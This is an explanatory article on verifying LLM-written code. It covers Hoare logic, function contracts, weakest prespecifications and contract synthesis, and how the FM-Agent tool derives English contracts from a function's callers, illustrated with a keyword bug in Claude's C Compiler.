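# Verifying LLM-written code without formal specifications: can callers' expectations take their place?

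## Function contracts and why piecewise proof needs them

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that software does what its developers intended. Testing, the usual alternative, checks a program on only some inputs. A proof can cover every input, but proofs become unmanageable as programs grow, so verifiers usually handle a large program one function at a time. A function is a named piece of code that other code can run by calling it. When one function calls another, the first is the caller and the second is the callee. To check a function by itself, a verifier needs its contract, or function specification, which states precisely what must hold when the call begins (the precondition) and what must hold when it returns (the postcondition).

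For most of the field's history, programmers supplied those contracts, and they at least knew what each function was for. When an AI coding agent has written the program, there may be no one who knows this, and researchers have begun to ask whether they can recover the contracts from the code that calls each function. The answer depends on what a contract does in a proof.

### Triples and rules

The idea of splitting a correctness argument into small claims is about as old as the modern computer. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace it to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949, in which he wanted the programmer to write down "definite assertions which can be checked individually". Robert Floyd made a formal method of this for flowcharts in 1967. Two years later Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, carried it over to ordinary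 program text. His central notation, in its modern form, is

{P} C {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. An example is {x ≥ 3} y := x + 2 {y ≥ 5}, where ":=" stores the value on the right in the variable on the left. With x = 3 the code leaves 5 in y, and with x = 10 it leaves 12. Loosening the precondition from x ≥ 3 to x ≥ 2 makes the triple false, because x = 2 leaves 4 in y.

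Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards from the condition wanted afterwards. If the code assigns x + 2 to y and we want y ≥ 5 afterwards, we replace y with x + 2 to get the condition that must hold before: x + 2 ≥ 5, or x ≥ 3. This is the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition before the code runs that ensures the wanted one afterwards. Four more rules build larger triples out of smaller ones. In the table, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

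| Rule | If these hold | then so does this |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} | {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} |
| Branch | {P ∧ B} C₁ {Q} and {P ∧ ¬B} C₂ {Q} | {P} if B then C₁ else C₂ {Q} |
| Loop | {I ∧ B} C {I} | {I} while B do C {I ∧ ¬B} |
| Consequence | P implies P′, {P′} C {Q′}, and Q′ implies Q | {P} C {Q} |

The sequence rule joins two pieces of code when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. The branch rule requires both arms to reach the same postcondition, and the proof of each arm may assume the result of the test. The loop rule needs a condition I, the loop invariant, that every pass through the loop preserves. If I holds before the loop, it still holds when the loop ends, however many passes there were, and the loop's test B is false. The consequence rule allows a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition than the one already proved.

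Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over whole numbers from zero up:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r - y; q := q + 1
```

If the program starts with x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). The loop then stops because 5 ≤ 2 is false. At every stage r + 5q = 17. The general form of this equation, x = r + y·q, is the invariant. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds one to q, which keeps the equation true for any x and y. By the loop rule, the equation still holds when the loop ends, and r < y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. The whole formal proof takes twelve lines. The rules don't produce the invariant, however, so a person or a program has to come up with it.

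The rules are sound. In Apt and Olderog's statement of the theorem, if the ordinary mathematical facts used in a proof are true, then every triple the rules yield is true of every run that finishes. Engineers also call a checking tool sound if it never accepts code that violates the stated contract. Stephen Cook showed in 1978 that the rules can prove every true triple, but only if the prover can use all true statements about the data and the language can express the intermediate conditions. No real tool has access to all those statements. A failed proof may therefore mean that the code has a bug, that an invariant was badly chosen, or that the tool could not establish a fact it needed. This is one reason why proving code correct and finding bugs in it make different demands on a specification.

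### What happens at a call

Hoare noted that his 1969 rules did not cover subroutines, now usually called functions. He suggested stating what must hold before and after a subroutine runs, proving it once, and using that result as a lemma in the proof of every program that calls the subroutine. He published rules for procedures in 1971.

The proof has two parts. The first, done once, shows {P} body {Q} for a function f with precondition P and postcondition Q, where body is the code inside f. The second is done at each call y := f(e), where the caller's proof must show that P holds for the actual argument e. It may then assume Q for the result, but nothing else about f. If the caller needs some condition R after the call, it is enough that P holds for e beforehand and that R holds for every result satisfying Q.

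Suppose the division program is the body of a function divide(x, y), which hands back q and r. Its precondition is y > 0, and its postcondition is x = r + y·q and r < y. A second function uses it to find an item in a table whose slots are numbered from 0:

```
lookup(table, key):
    n := length(table)
    (q, r) := divide(key, n)
    return table[r]
```

With key 17 and a table of five slots, the function reads slot 2. A read beyond the end of the table can crash a program or expose memory that belongs to something else. Suppose lookup requires as its precondition that the table have at least one slot. Then n > 0, which is the precondition of divide with n in place of y. After the call, the proof may assume r < n, which is what a safe read requires. This argument doesn't depend on the loop inside divide, so if a programmer replaced the slow subtraction with the processor's division instruction,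 only the proof of divide would need redoing.

Both functions are correct. Here is what happens to their proofs when someone gets the contract of divide wrong.

| Contract given to divide | Effect |
|---|---|
| No postcondition | The proof of lookup fails, since it may assume nothing about r |
| Postcondition too weak: only x = r + y·q | The proof of lookup fails. The answer q = 0, r = 17 would satisfy this contract and lead to slot 17 of a five-slot table |
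| Postcondition too strong: adds q ≥ 1 | The proof of divide fails, because 3 divided by 5 gives q = 0 |
| Precondition too strong: x ≥ y | The proof of lookup fails, because the key may be 3 and the table five slots long |
| No precondition | Both proofs succeed, yet divide(17, 0) runs forever |

The failures in the first four rows are all false alarms, reports of a defect where the code has none. They waste time, and can waste a lot of it in a large program, but they do not let a bad program through. The last row is odder, because Hoare's original proof of the division program has no precondition and is still valid, since a triple covers only the runs that finish.

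A proof that relies on a function's postcondition can be wrong if nobody checks that the function satisfies it. Suppose another caller computes 100/q immediately after calling divide, and a checker accepts the caller because divide's postcondition includes q ≥ 1. If nobody checks divide against that clause, the program passes but crashes on 3 divided by 5, where q is 0. In the extreme case, the postcondition is false, such as 0 = 1, and a proof of the caller can derive anything from it.

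Both proofs would still succeed if lookup read a wrong slot that was still inside the table, because its contract doesn't specify which slot is correct. A proof that code meets its contract doesn't show that the contract captures what people wanted.

Without contracts, a verifier could copy the callee's body into the caller at each call. This works well enough for two functions, but in a chain of eleven functions, each calling the next one twice, it produces 1,024 copies of the last function. If a function calls itself, the copying never ends. Compositional verification checks each function alone, using only the contracts of the functions it calls. It needs one body proof per function, but every function must have a usable contract.

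### The same division of duties elsewhere

Programmers who never write a proof can work this way too. Bertrand Meyer built contracts into his programming language Eiffel, and *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains them with the example of a Paris courier. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours, but need not deal with anything too big, too heavy or unpaid. In software, the caller is the client and the function it calls is the supplier. An Eiffel function has a "require" clause for the precondition and an "ensure" clause for the postcondition. If the programmer leaves one out, it counts as True, which every state of the program satisfies.

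Meyer also uses contracts to decide whose bug it is. A violated precondition is the caller's fault, and a violated postcondition is the callee's. He therefore opposed testing for bad inputs everywhere just in case. Under his rule, a condition belongs either in the contract or in an "if" inside the function, never in both. He left that choice to the programmer, calling it "essentially a pragmatic decision about division of labor". The divide function could require y > 0, or it could accept zero and return an error code. Both designs are sensible, so a function can have more than one reasonable contract, which makes a lost contract harder to reconstruct.

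Eiffel can check these clauses while the program runs. This checking covers only the runs that occur, so it can find bugs but cannot prove their absence. Even a partial contract is useful for this kind of checking.

The general form of this idea is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one proves a part correct under assumptions about its surroundings and then proves those assumptions. It developed out of work on programs whose parts run at the same time. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) specified each process in a network by a pair of assertions modeled on preconditions and postconditions. Cliff Jones developed a version for programs that share memory, called rely-guarantee. *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* describes splitting up a system in the same two steps, first stating what a component assumes about its environment and then proving that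 the other components satisfy that assumption.

Circular reasoning is a risk when components run side by side. Suppose component A behaves well if B does, and B behaves well if A does. It does not follow that both behave well, because if both misbehave, each statement is still true, since its "if" part is false. Misra and Chandy solved this by requiring each component to keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption has held. Then neither can be the first to fail, and a step-by-step argument shows that neither ever does. This works for guarantees that "nothing bad happens", where any violation occurs at a definite moment.

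### Functions that call each other

Recursion, where a function calls itself directly or through others, raises the same worry in sequential programs. Take two functions on whole numbers:

```
even(n): if n = 0 return true  else return odd(n - 1)
odd(n):  if n = 0 return false else return even(n - 1)
```

Under their contracts, even returns true exactly when n is even, and odd returns true exactly when n is odd. The proof of each function relies on the other's contract. Hoare's 1971 rule permits this by letting the proof of a function's body use "the desired conclusion as a hypothesis" (quoted in Apt and Olderog).

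This reasoning is an induction on the depth of nested calls, so it isn't circular. Any call that finishes contains only finitely many nested calls. The innermost call makes no further calls, so the proof of its body holds without the hypothesis. The call around it relies only on an inner call that has already met its contract, and so on outwards. For even(3), the chain runs through odd(2) and even(1) to odd(0), which returns false, and each caller correctly returns the same answer. The argument works for any number of functions that call one another in a ring.

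However, only calls that finish have a finite depth. Suppose a function f has "return f(n)" as its entire body, and its postcondition is that the result is 42, or even that 0 = 1. If we assume that the inner call satisfies the contract, it follows immediately that the outer call does too. This proof is valid because f never returns and so never breaks its contract. Hoare's rules establish partial correctness, which covers only runs that finish. Total correctness also requires that the program finish.

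Termination needs a separate argument. Turing described the essentials in 1949, which are to find a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. Apt and Olderog give a rule for recursive procedures that lets a proof assume the contract for an inner call only if some whole-number expression, never below zero, is smaller at that call than it was on entry. In even and odd, that expression is n. The function f has no such expression, so the rule blocks its bogus proof. For the division loop the expression is r, which decreases only if y > 0, so a proof of total correctness would have exposed the missing precondition.

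### Who can write the contracts?

All of this requires someone to write the contracts first. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, distinguishes specification, which describes what code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it. He observes that verification tools go unused without specifications, and adds that a specification can be tested only against what the user has in mind.

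For decades, writing contracts got little attention because writing the proofs was harder. Large language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, have made proofs much easier to write, so the bottleneck is now the contracts. The same models also drive coding agents, which write, run and revise whole programs with little human involvement. Anthropic used one to build Claude's C Compiler, a program that translates C into machine code. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026), which presents a tool that infers contracts from callers, counts 4,957 functions in the compiler's 143,000 lines (4,910 elsewhere in the paper). At ten minutes per contract, one person who already knew what to write would need about twenty working weeks to specify them all.

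Ding and colleagues say that usually nobody does, because developers "often lack a deep understanding of the generated code". They repeat this claim several times without citing a study. It is plausible, but much of the case for inferring contracts depends on it, so it is worth checking against evidence from other sources.

The most direct experiment is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards everyone answered twelve questions about their own program. The agent users had finished the task faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. The gap appeared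 in three of the four types of question, including the one closest to knowing a function's contract, which asked what a given piece of code was for. The participants were students, though, and the program was tiny.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found a milder effect. Their 35 participants, some of them professional developers, wrote one short Java function alone and one with a chat assistant, then looked for errors that the experimenters had planted. They found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the assistant, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. The unseen code is probably the closest match to a compiler that an agent built on its own. But the participants had a written description of the intended behaviour to check the code against throughout, so the study doesn't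 show whether they could have supplied a specification themselves.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) describes a small study in which ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, to add features to a realistic, unfamiliar application of 67,000 lines. One participant's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the participant scored zero out of 14 when asked to explain the work and admitted to not having really looked at any files. Four others, whose code passed 104.5 tests on average, explained their work well, so developers who use an agent can still understand what they produce. In an experiment with 21 people, Alakmeh and colleagues likewise found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI, according to a summary by Oertel and colleagues.

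Reports from working programmers tend to support this worry. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and similar sources and found repeated accounts of people gradually losing their understanding of code, without noticing, while it worked and passed its tests. They did not try to estimate how common the problem is. Teams interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described accepting code before they could explain it, and some then relied on the agent to diagnose bugs.

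So the premise has some support, strongest for small programs and inexperienced programmers. None of these studies involved developers writing preconditions and postconditions for functions an agent had produced, or a program with thousands of functions that no person had read. People would probably do no better in those settings than on a game of tic-tac-toe, but nobody has measured it.

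## What a caller's code implies about the function it calls

In the previous section, lookup needed divide to return a remainder smaller than the number of slots in the table. Someone who had lost divide's contract could recover this requirement by reading lookup. The same method works for other calls. The code before a call determines which arguments the function can receive, which gives a precondition. The code after it determines which results are acceptable, which gives a postcondition.

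Here is a caller that works on integers. It requires n ≥ 1 and must finish with y > 10. Nobody has specified f.

```
caller(n):
    x := n - 1
    r := f(x)
    y := r + 5
```

Before the call, n is at least 1 and x is one less than n, so x can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, but never negative. The precondition is therefore x ≥ 0. After the call only one assignment remains, and Hoare's assignment rule deals with it. Replacing y with r + 5 in y > 10 gives r + 5 > 10, or r > 5, which is the weakest precondition of the code after the call. Together:

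{x ≥ 0} f {r > 5}

This is a caller-derived contract, and it is exact for this caller, meaning that y ends up above 10 for every permitted n if and only if f meets the contract. If f(3) returned 5, for example, the caller would finish with y = 10 when n = 4. Every x from 0 up is likewise passed to f for some permitted n, so a checker using this contract would catch every wrong result that matters to the caller and raise no false alarms.

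Ding and colleagues base FM-Agent on the same idea. They define the "expected specification" of a callee as a pair of conditions, P and Q. The caller's code ensures P just before the call, and the rest of the caller requires Q just after it. FM-Agent has a language model write P and Q in English instead of calculating them.

### How much of the function's purpose survives

Suppose the developer wanted f to return x² + 6. That function satisfies the contract, since its result is never below 6. But so does a function that always returns 6, or one that returns a random number above 5. The contract covers only what this caller needs, which can be much less than what the developer wanted f to do.

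The caller's own postcondition determines how much less. In the table, the code stays the same and only what the caller must achieve changes.

| The caller must achieve | So for x ≥ 0, f must satisfy | Does "always return 6" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| y > 10 | r > 5 | Yes |
| y > n | r > x − 4 | No, it fails at x = 10 |
| y = n² − 2n + 12 | r = x² + 6 | No, it fails at x = 1 |

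Only the last row recovers the intended function, and only because the caller's postcondition already contains the same formula in a different form. A derived contract is only as strong as the specification it came from, so if nobody has specified what the caller should achieve, any f is acceptable.

In practice the first row is rarely that empty, because most checkers add their own requirements, such as a ban on reading beyond the end of a table. That ban is the only requirement we have for lookup, and it gives the contract {y > 0} divide {r < y}. A version of divide that always returns zero for both q and r would pass, because the contract no longer includes x = r + y·q, the equation that division is meant to satisfy.

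The loss can grow as we move from callers to the functions they call. Say f computes its result r by calling another function, square, and adding 6. We derived r > 5 for f, so square must return s with s + 6 > 5, or s > −1. A square function that always returns 0 satisfies this. The contract of f would not expose the mistake, because it already leaves out the squaring.

A mistake in the caller also affects the condition derived for f. If the programmer typed y := r − 5 instead of y := r + 5, the derivation gives r > 15, and the correct f fails because f(0) is 6. There is a bug, since the caller finishes with y = 1 when n = 1, but the checker reports it in f instead of in the caller.

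So deriving a function's contract from its caller requires the caller to have a good contract. We can derive the caller's contract from its own callers, and so on up to an entry function, which has no caller inside the codebase. The entry function's contract must come from somewhere else.

### The weakest prespecification

The theory behind this is about forty years old, and its inventors had a different use in mind. In *The Weakest Prespecification*, Hoare and He (1985) considered a programmer who has not yet written a program for a task R, but has decided to do it in two steps and knows what the second step, Q, will do. They asked what the first step must achieve.

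Edsger Dijkstra had already answered a narrower form of this question with his calculus of weakest preconditions, where R describes only the final values of the variables. Hoare and He let R relate the final values to the initial ones, as in "y ends up greater than n was at the start". They also let Q be a specification that nobody has implemented yet. The second extension is useful here because the code after a call often contains further calls, and a compositional proof relies only on the contracts of the functions being called.

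They treated programs and specifications alike as relations, meaning sets of pairs, each consisting of a starting state and a final state. A program P meets a specification R if every pair in P is also in R, which they write P ⊆ R. The program P;Q runs P and then Q. The weakest prespecification, written Q \ R, is the most general specification for the first step, and one law defines it:

P ⊆ Q \ R exactly when P;Q ⊆ R

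Hoare and He compare this to whole-number division that discards the remainder, where n ≤ r ÷ m exactly when n × m ≤ r. With r = 17 and m = 5, the quotient 3 is the largest whole number we can multiply by 5 without exceeding 17. Similarly, Q \ R is the largest relation that can come before Q without breaking R, so any first step outside it can lead to a final state that R forbids.

They also define a mirror image, the weakest postspecification R / P, for when the first step is fixed and the second is missing. A function call has fixed code on both sides, so we need both operations. If A is the code before the call and B is the code after it, then A;f;B meets R exactly when

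f ⊆ (B \ R) / A

For the caller above, the right-hand side says that if x ≥ 0, then r > 5.

Several of their laws make the calculation easier to organise. To meet two requirements with the help of the same Q, the first step must satisfy both weakest prespecifications, so we can work out each one separately and join the results with "and". If the code after the call may take either of two paths that f cannot control, f's result must suit both. The journal article *The Weakest Prespecification* (1987) followed two years later.

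A caller-derived contract needs a separate requirement that f finish, or a function that never returns will satisfy it. In the simplest version of the calculus, such a function is the empty relation, which is a subset of every R, so it meets every specification. Hoare and He found this unacceptable because a program that never ends is among the least useful. They instead modeled it as a program that might do anything, which makes it fail nearly every specification. The problem is the gap between partial and total correctness, which also made it possible to "prove" that 0 = 1 with a function that calls itself forever.

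### A caller with two unknown functions

So far f has been the only unknown in the caller. Real functions tend to call several others, and if nobody wrote any contracts, all of them are unknown at once. *Maximal Specification Synthesis* (Albarghouthi, Dillig and Gurfinkel, 2016) looks for the most permissive contract for each unknown function that still guarantees the calling program is correct. One proposed use is to start at a program's main function, infer contracts for the functions it calls, verify those functions against those inferred contracts, and continue down through the calls.

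For a single unknown call, their method is abduction, which means working out what we would have to assume in order to reach a given conclusion. Their formula is ∀(everything else). χ ⇒ C, where χ describes the known code, C is the condition we want, and "everything else" covers all variables except the arguments and result of the unknown function. In our example it becomes:

for all n and y: if n ≥ 1, x = n − 1 and y = r + 5, then y > 10

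A solver can remove n and y from this by a standard procedure called quantifier elimination, leaving "if x ≥ 0, then r > 5". If such a problem has a solution, it has exactly one weakest solution.

With two unknown functions that is no longer true. Suppose a caller gets x from f and y from g, and needs x + y ≥ 1. Each of these pairs of contracts is enough:

| Contract for f | Contract for g |
|---|---|
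| x ≥ 0 | y ≥ 1 |
| x ≥ 1 | y ≥ 0 |
| x ≥ 3 | y ≥ −2 |

The list is infinite in both directions, and no pair is weaker than the others, because allowing one function more means allowing the other less. Albarghouthi and colleagues therefore call a set of contracts maximal if we cannot weaken one without strengthening another or losing the guarantee. For the requirement x + y ≥ 0, Albarghouthi, in *Specification Synthesis via Generalized Abduction*, lists x ≥ −1 with y ≥ 1 next to the even split, and it is just as maximal, though the even split might seem more natural.

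This matters a lot for finding bugs. Suppose f always returns at least 3 and g at least −2, so the program is correct. If the tool chooses the first pair in the table, g fails its check, which is a false alarm. The only exact requirement is the joint one, x + y ≥ 1, and we can't check it by looking at g alone. The consequences are milder for a proof, because any pair in the table will do if both functions pass, though a correct program may fail under one pair and succeed under another.

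The 2016 algorithm chooses a pair by starting from specific values and loosening one contract at a time. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, it would arrive at the first pair, and starting from x = 3 and y = −2, at the third. The implementation looks for starting values that allow as many paths through the program as possible. This is a sensible way to get permissive contracts, but it doesn't take into account what the developer wanted g to do. *Data-Driven Abductive Inference of Library Specifications* (Zhou, Dickerson and colleagues, 2021) later added the functions' observed behaviour as a second source of evidence.

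If a caller uses one unknown function twice, the same contract must apply to both calls, which can remove the trade-off. For example, if the two results must add up to at least 2, the only maximal contract is that every result is at least 1.

Loops take more work, since the number of calls may have no limit. Albarghouthi and colleagues illustrate this with a small locking program, in which l is 0 or 1 and p never changes:

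```
l := 0
repeat any number of times:
    if p = 1 then l := lock(l)
    if p ≠ 1 then l := 0 else check that l = 1
```

The tool begins by letting `lock` return anything. A verifier finds a failing run with one pass through the loop, where `lock` receives 0 and returns 0. Abduction then produces a first contract: given 0, return 1. The verifier next finds a failing run with two passes, because the second call receives 1 and the contract doesn't cover that case. The new contract is to return 1 for any input, which lets the verifier prove the program correct for any number of passes. This contract is like "always return 6", since a function that returned 1 and locked nothing would meet it.

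Their largest experiment used six Windows device driver programs from a verification competition. Drivers call routines in the core of the operating system. The core is too complex to analyse each time, so engineers usually write simple stand-ins called stubs. The researchers removed the stubs for four routines and had their tool infer contracts from the drivers' code, using correctness conditions already in the drivers. Inferring each contract took between a fraction of a second and about three minutes. The researchers inspected the contracts by hand and found that each was either equivalent to the original stub or allowed more behaviour than the stub did.

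The behaviour that engineers had written by hand would satisfy every inferred contract, which is encouraging. The contracts also show how little a correct caller may need from the functions it calls. In two versions of a keyboard driver, the contract for the routine IofCompleteRequest was "true", so any implementation would satisfy it. In one of those versions, the contract for another routine left out a variable that the hand-written stub sets, because the driver's correctness didn't depend on it.

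The setting was favourable in some ways. The competition's simplified versions of the drivers did not handle dynamic memory, and the tool supported only linear integer arithmetic. In general the algorithm may run forever, although the researchers did not see its abduction step do so on their benchmarks. Some problems have no maximal answer that the chosen logic can express. For example, if a function returns real numbers and one result must never be exactly 1 more than another, a maximal contract can consist of infinitely many separate intervals.

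### Merging the needs of several callers

A function may also have several callers, each implying a different contract. To check the function against a single contract, a checker has to merge them. Suppose one caller implies precondition P1 and postcondition Q1, and another implies P2 and Q2. The two obvious ways to combine them differ only in the postcondition.

| Rule | Merged precondition | Merged postcondition |
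|---|---|---|
| All at once | P1 or P2 | Q1 and Q2 |
| Case by case | P1 or P2 | (P1 implies Q1) and (P2 implies Q2) |

In the case-by-case rule, P1 and P2 inside the postcondition refer to the state at the moment of the call.

Suppose f(i) = 2i has two callers. One passes only i ≥ 0 and needs a result r ≥ 0, and the other passes only i < 0 and needs r < 0. Doubling a number keeps its sign, so f serves both callers. But no function can satisfy the all-at-once rule here, because it would have to accept every integer and return a number that is both r ≥ 0 and r < 0. The case-by-case rule requires r ≥ 0 when i ≥ 0 and r < 0 when i < 0, which f satisfies.

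The all-at-once rule fails here because it doesn't track which input went with which need. This happens in real tools such as jContracts, whose documentation page *Contract inheritance* describes a method with no valid return value, because its combined postconditions require an integer that is both at most zero and greater than one hundred.

The rule can also be too strict without being contradictory. Suppose the f that should return x² + 6 has a second caller that passes x ≥ 10 and needs r > 50. Merging all at once requires r > 50 for every x from 0 up, and the correct function fails for x = 0 through 6. Merging case by case requires r > 5 in general and r > 50 when x ≥ 10. The correct function passes, and the function that always returns 6 now fails. Extra callers can therefore make a derived contract more informative if the merging keeps their cases separate.

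Still, the all-at-once rule is safe whenever a function's body passes it. Suppose we have proved {P1 or P2} body {Q1 and Q2}. P1 implies "P1 or P2", and "Q1 and Q2" implies Q1, so Hoare's consequence rule gives {P1} body {Q1}. The same argument gives {P2} body {Q2}, so the body meets both callers' contracts. Ecma International's *ECMA-367* (2006), the standard for the Eiffel language, calls one contract a subcontract of another if its precondition is the same or weaker and its postcondition is the same or stronger. The all-at-once rule always produces a subcontract of every caller's contract. It can reject good functions, but as long as somebody checks the body, it won't approve a function that fails to meet a caller's contract.

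The case-by-case rule is also safe and adds no requirements, because a body meets the merged contract exactly when it meets both original contracts. If P1 holds at the call, the merged postcondition yields Q1, and if P2 holds, it yields Q2. Conversely, a body that meets both original contracts satisfies both implications in the merged postcondition. The reasoning comes from Hoare and He, who treat a contract with precondition b and relation R as "not b, or R". Whoever specified the function promised that b would be true, so if b is false, they cannot require anything of the function.

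Designers of specification languages reached the same rule. *Desugaring JML Method Specifications* (Raghavan and Leavens, 2000) explains how JML, a language for writing contracts for Java programs, handles a function with several cases. JML joins the preconditions with "or" and requires each postcondition only if its own precondition was true before the function ran, which it expresses by wrapping that precondition in `\old( )`.

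That marker matters when a function changes the data that its precondition describes. For example, a function might remove and return the top item of a stack, or report an error if the stack is empty. Removing the only item leaves the stack empty, so if we tested "the stack is empty" after the function ran, the contract would require an error from a call that had worked correctly.

The case-by-case rule can also produce an impossible contract, but only where the cases overlap. *Multiple Behaviors*, a tutorial for the JML contract checker OpenJML, gives the example of a function that checks its input in two ways and must raise a different kind of error for each failed check. If an input fails both checks, the function would have to raise two errors at once. Callers can conflict in the same way. If two callers can pass the same argument to f but need incompatible results, one of them will break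 its own contract whatever f returns. Such a conflict is useful to find because it shows a mistake in a caller or its contract that no change to f can fix.

Ding and colleagues give the all-at-once rule as a formula in their description of FM-Agent, but they say it only illustrates the idea. Their conditions are English sentences, so a language model merges them and may have to rephrase them to deal with repetition or possible conflicts. The doubling function is therefore a counterexample to the formula, but it doesn't show that the tool goes wrong. A model could easily write that the result is negative exactly when the argument is, which meets both callers' expectations. It could also write something vaguer that fails both, because neither rule's guarantee carries over to a merge in free text. To restore a guarantee, a checker would have to confirm that the merged contract covers every caller's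 precondition and ensures every caller's postcondition. A solver can check this for formulas, but checking it for English sentences takes another judgment from a language model.

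## The case for caller-derived specifications in plain language

When a language model merges contracts in free text, the result comes with no guarantee, but Ding and colleagues, who presented FM-Agent in April 2026, give two reasons to write contracts in English. First, people describe what software should do in English, in design documents and in prompts to coding agents, while existing verifiers accept only formulas. Second, English lets a writer leave out details that a formula must specify, which makes it practical to start with a contract for a whole program and add detail while working down to its smaller functions.

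Their separate argument for reading the callers is that whoever writes a function call, whether a person or a model, usually has a job in mind for the callee and writes the surrounding code to fit it. That code prepares suitable arguments and uses the result in ways that make sense only if the callee has done its job. A mistake in the callee's body doesn't change this code, so the callers may still show correctly what the function should do when the body is wrong. If a contract is inferred from the body alone and describes it accurately, the body will pass even if it contains bugs.

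Callers also show which inputs a function never receives. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) discusses a bug report about storebuffer, a helper function that writes one character into memory and moves to the next position without checking whether any room is left. Most language models that see this function without its callers warn that it could write past the end of the available memory, and a test program can make it do that. But the test program uses storebuffer in a way that its developers never intended or used themselves. A precondition derived from the real callers should rule out this false alarm.

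### A keyword that the compiler rejects

Ding and colleagues illustrate their argument with a bug in Claude's C Compiler, or CCC. One of the first things a compiler does is to split a program's text into words. The function from_keyword decides whether a word is one that the C language reserves for itself, such as "int" or "return". In outline, it works like this:

```
from_keyword(s, gnu_extensions):
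    first := first character of s
    if first is not one of 16 listed characters: return None
    if s matches a known keyword: return Some(that keyword)
    return None
```

The second argument controls whether the function also recognises some extra keywords from GNU's dialect of C. "None" means the word is not a keyword. The test on the first character saves time by rejecting many words without comparing them with the whole list. But "n" is not among the 16 characters, so the function wrongly rejects "nullptr", which stands for a pointer to nothing and became a C keyword in the C23 standard.

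The researchers compared two English contracts for this function. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the first from the body alone, while the second also drew on the callers.

| | Body-derived contract | Caller-derived contract |
|---|---|---|
| When to return a keyword | s exactly matches a known C or GCC keyword | s is a reserved keyword, including those of the C standards from C89 to C23 |
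| When to return None | s matches no keyword, which includes every s that starts with a character outside the 16 | s is any other identifier |
| Result of checking the body | Passes | Fails, because of "nullptr" |

The first contract includes the bug as if it were a requirement. The second omits the 16 characters, so a checker can detect that the filter rejects too much.

However, the callers probably didn't supply everything in the second contract. A caller of from_keyword uses it to check whether a word is a keyword, so the caller doesn't need to contain a list of them. FM-Agent also gives the model relevant parts of the C standard, and the phrase about C89 to C23 most likely comes from there. The callers can show that the function's job is to recognise every keyword, regardless of its first letter. The example is good evidence that callers and outside knowledge can together expose a bug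 that isn't apparent from the function's body, but weaker evidence that callers can do so on their own.

### From the entry function down

To use the callers' expectations, FM-Agent has to process a function's callers before the function itself. It begins by building a call graph, a map of which functions call which. Consider a small program:

```
main   calls  parse, log
parse  calls  expr
expr   calls  term
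term   calls  expr, log
```

The functions expr and term call each other, so neither can come first. FM-Agent treats each such group of functions as a single unit, which leaves a graph without cycles. It then sorts this graph into layers, starting with the entry functions. Every other function goes in the first layer after all its callers outside its own group. Here the layers are main, then parse, then expr and term together, and finally log. Although main calls log directly, log comes last because term calls it too.

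Functions in the same layer don't depend on one another's contracts, except within a ring, so the model can write their contracts at the same time. Ding and colleagues also divide each program into phases that FM-Agent can process in parallel. In a compiler, for example, one phase splits up the text and another works out its grammatical structure. Most calls stay within a phase, but some don't. CCC, a compiler with almost 5,000 functions, has 13 phases. The deepest has 19 layers and the median has 10, so no phase needs more than 19 successive rounds of contract writing.

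For each function, the model writes a precondition and a postcondition from up to three sources: the callers' expectations, domain knowledge from standards and documentation, and the function's own body. FM-Agent first splits the standards and documentation by component so that the model sees only the relevant part. The model then writes down the function's expectations of each callee, which it uses to specify the next layer. If a function has several callers, the model merges their expectations, as described in the previous section.

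An entry function has no callers, so its contract can come only from domain knowledge and its own body. A C compiler is a favourable case because the C standard is long and precise. For a new kind of system, the developers have to write such documents themselves. Functions that call each other in a ring are another weak spot. The model writes all their contracts at once, before it has the expectations of the callers in the ring, so it reads those callers' bodies instead.

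The contract is also still based partly on the function's own body, so it can repeat the body's mistakes. Ding and colleagues accept this risk because even a buggy body contains useful information. In the from_keyword example, the model was given a body with a faulty filter and left the filter out of the contract, but one example can't establish how often this happens.

Programmers who write contracts by hand often prefer to start with the callees and work up. The researchers think this is reasonable when people know what each function is for, since they can then write down the intended behaviour in either order. Working upwards also lets them reuse definitions from the callees' contracts and saves them from having to write a formal contract for the entire system first. But there may be nobody who knows what each function in an agent's code is for, and a tool that starts with the callees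 must then rely mainly on the function bodies. Specifications in English also have less need for reusable definitions.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) nevertheless combines English contracts with the bottom-up order. Its tool, NLForge, summarises every callee before it analyses the caller. NLForge looks for safety errors, such as reads beyond the end of a table. An accurate summary of what a callee actually does helps to find them, because such a read is an error whatever the programmer wanted. The summary is less useful for deciding whether from_keyword should have accepted "nullptr".

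### Checking a body against an English contract

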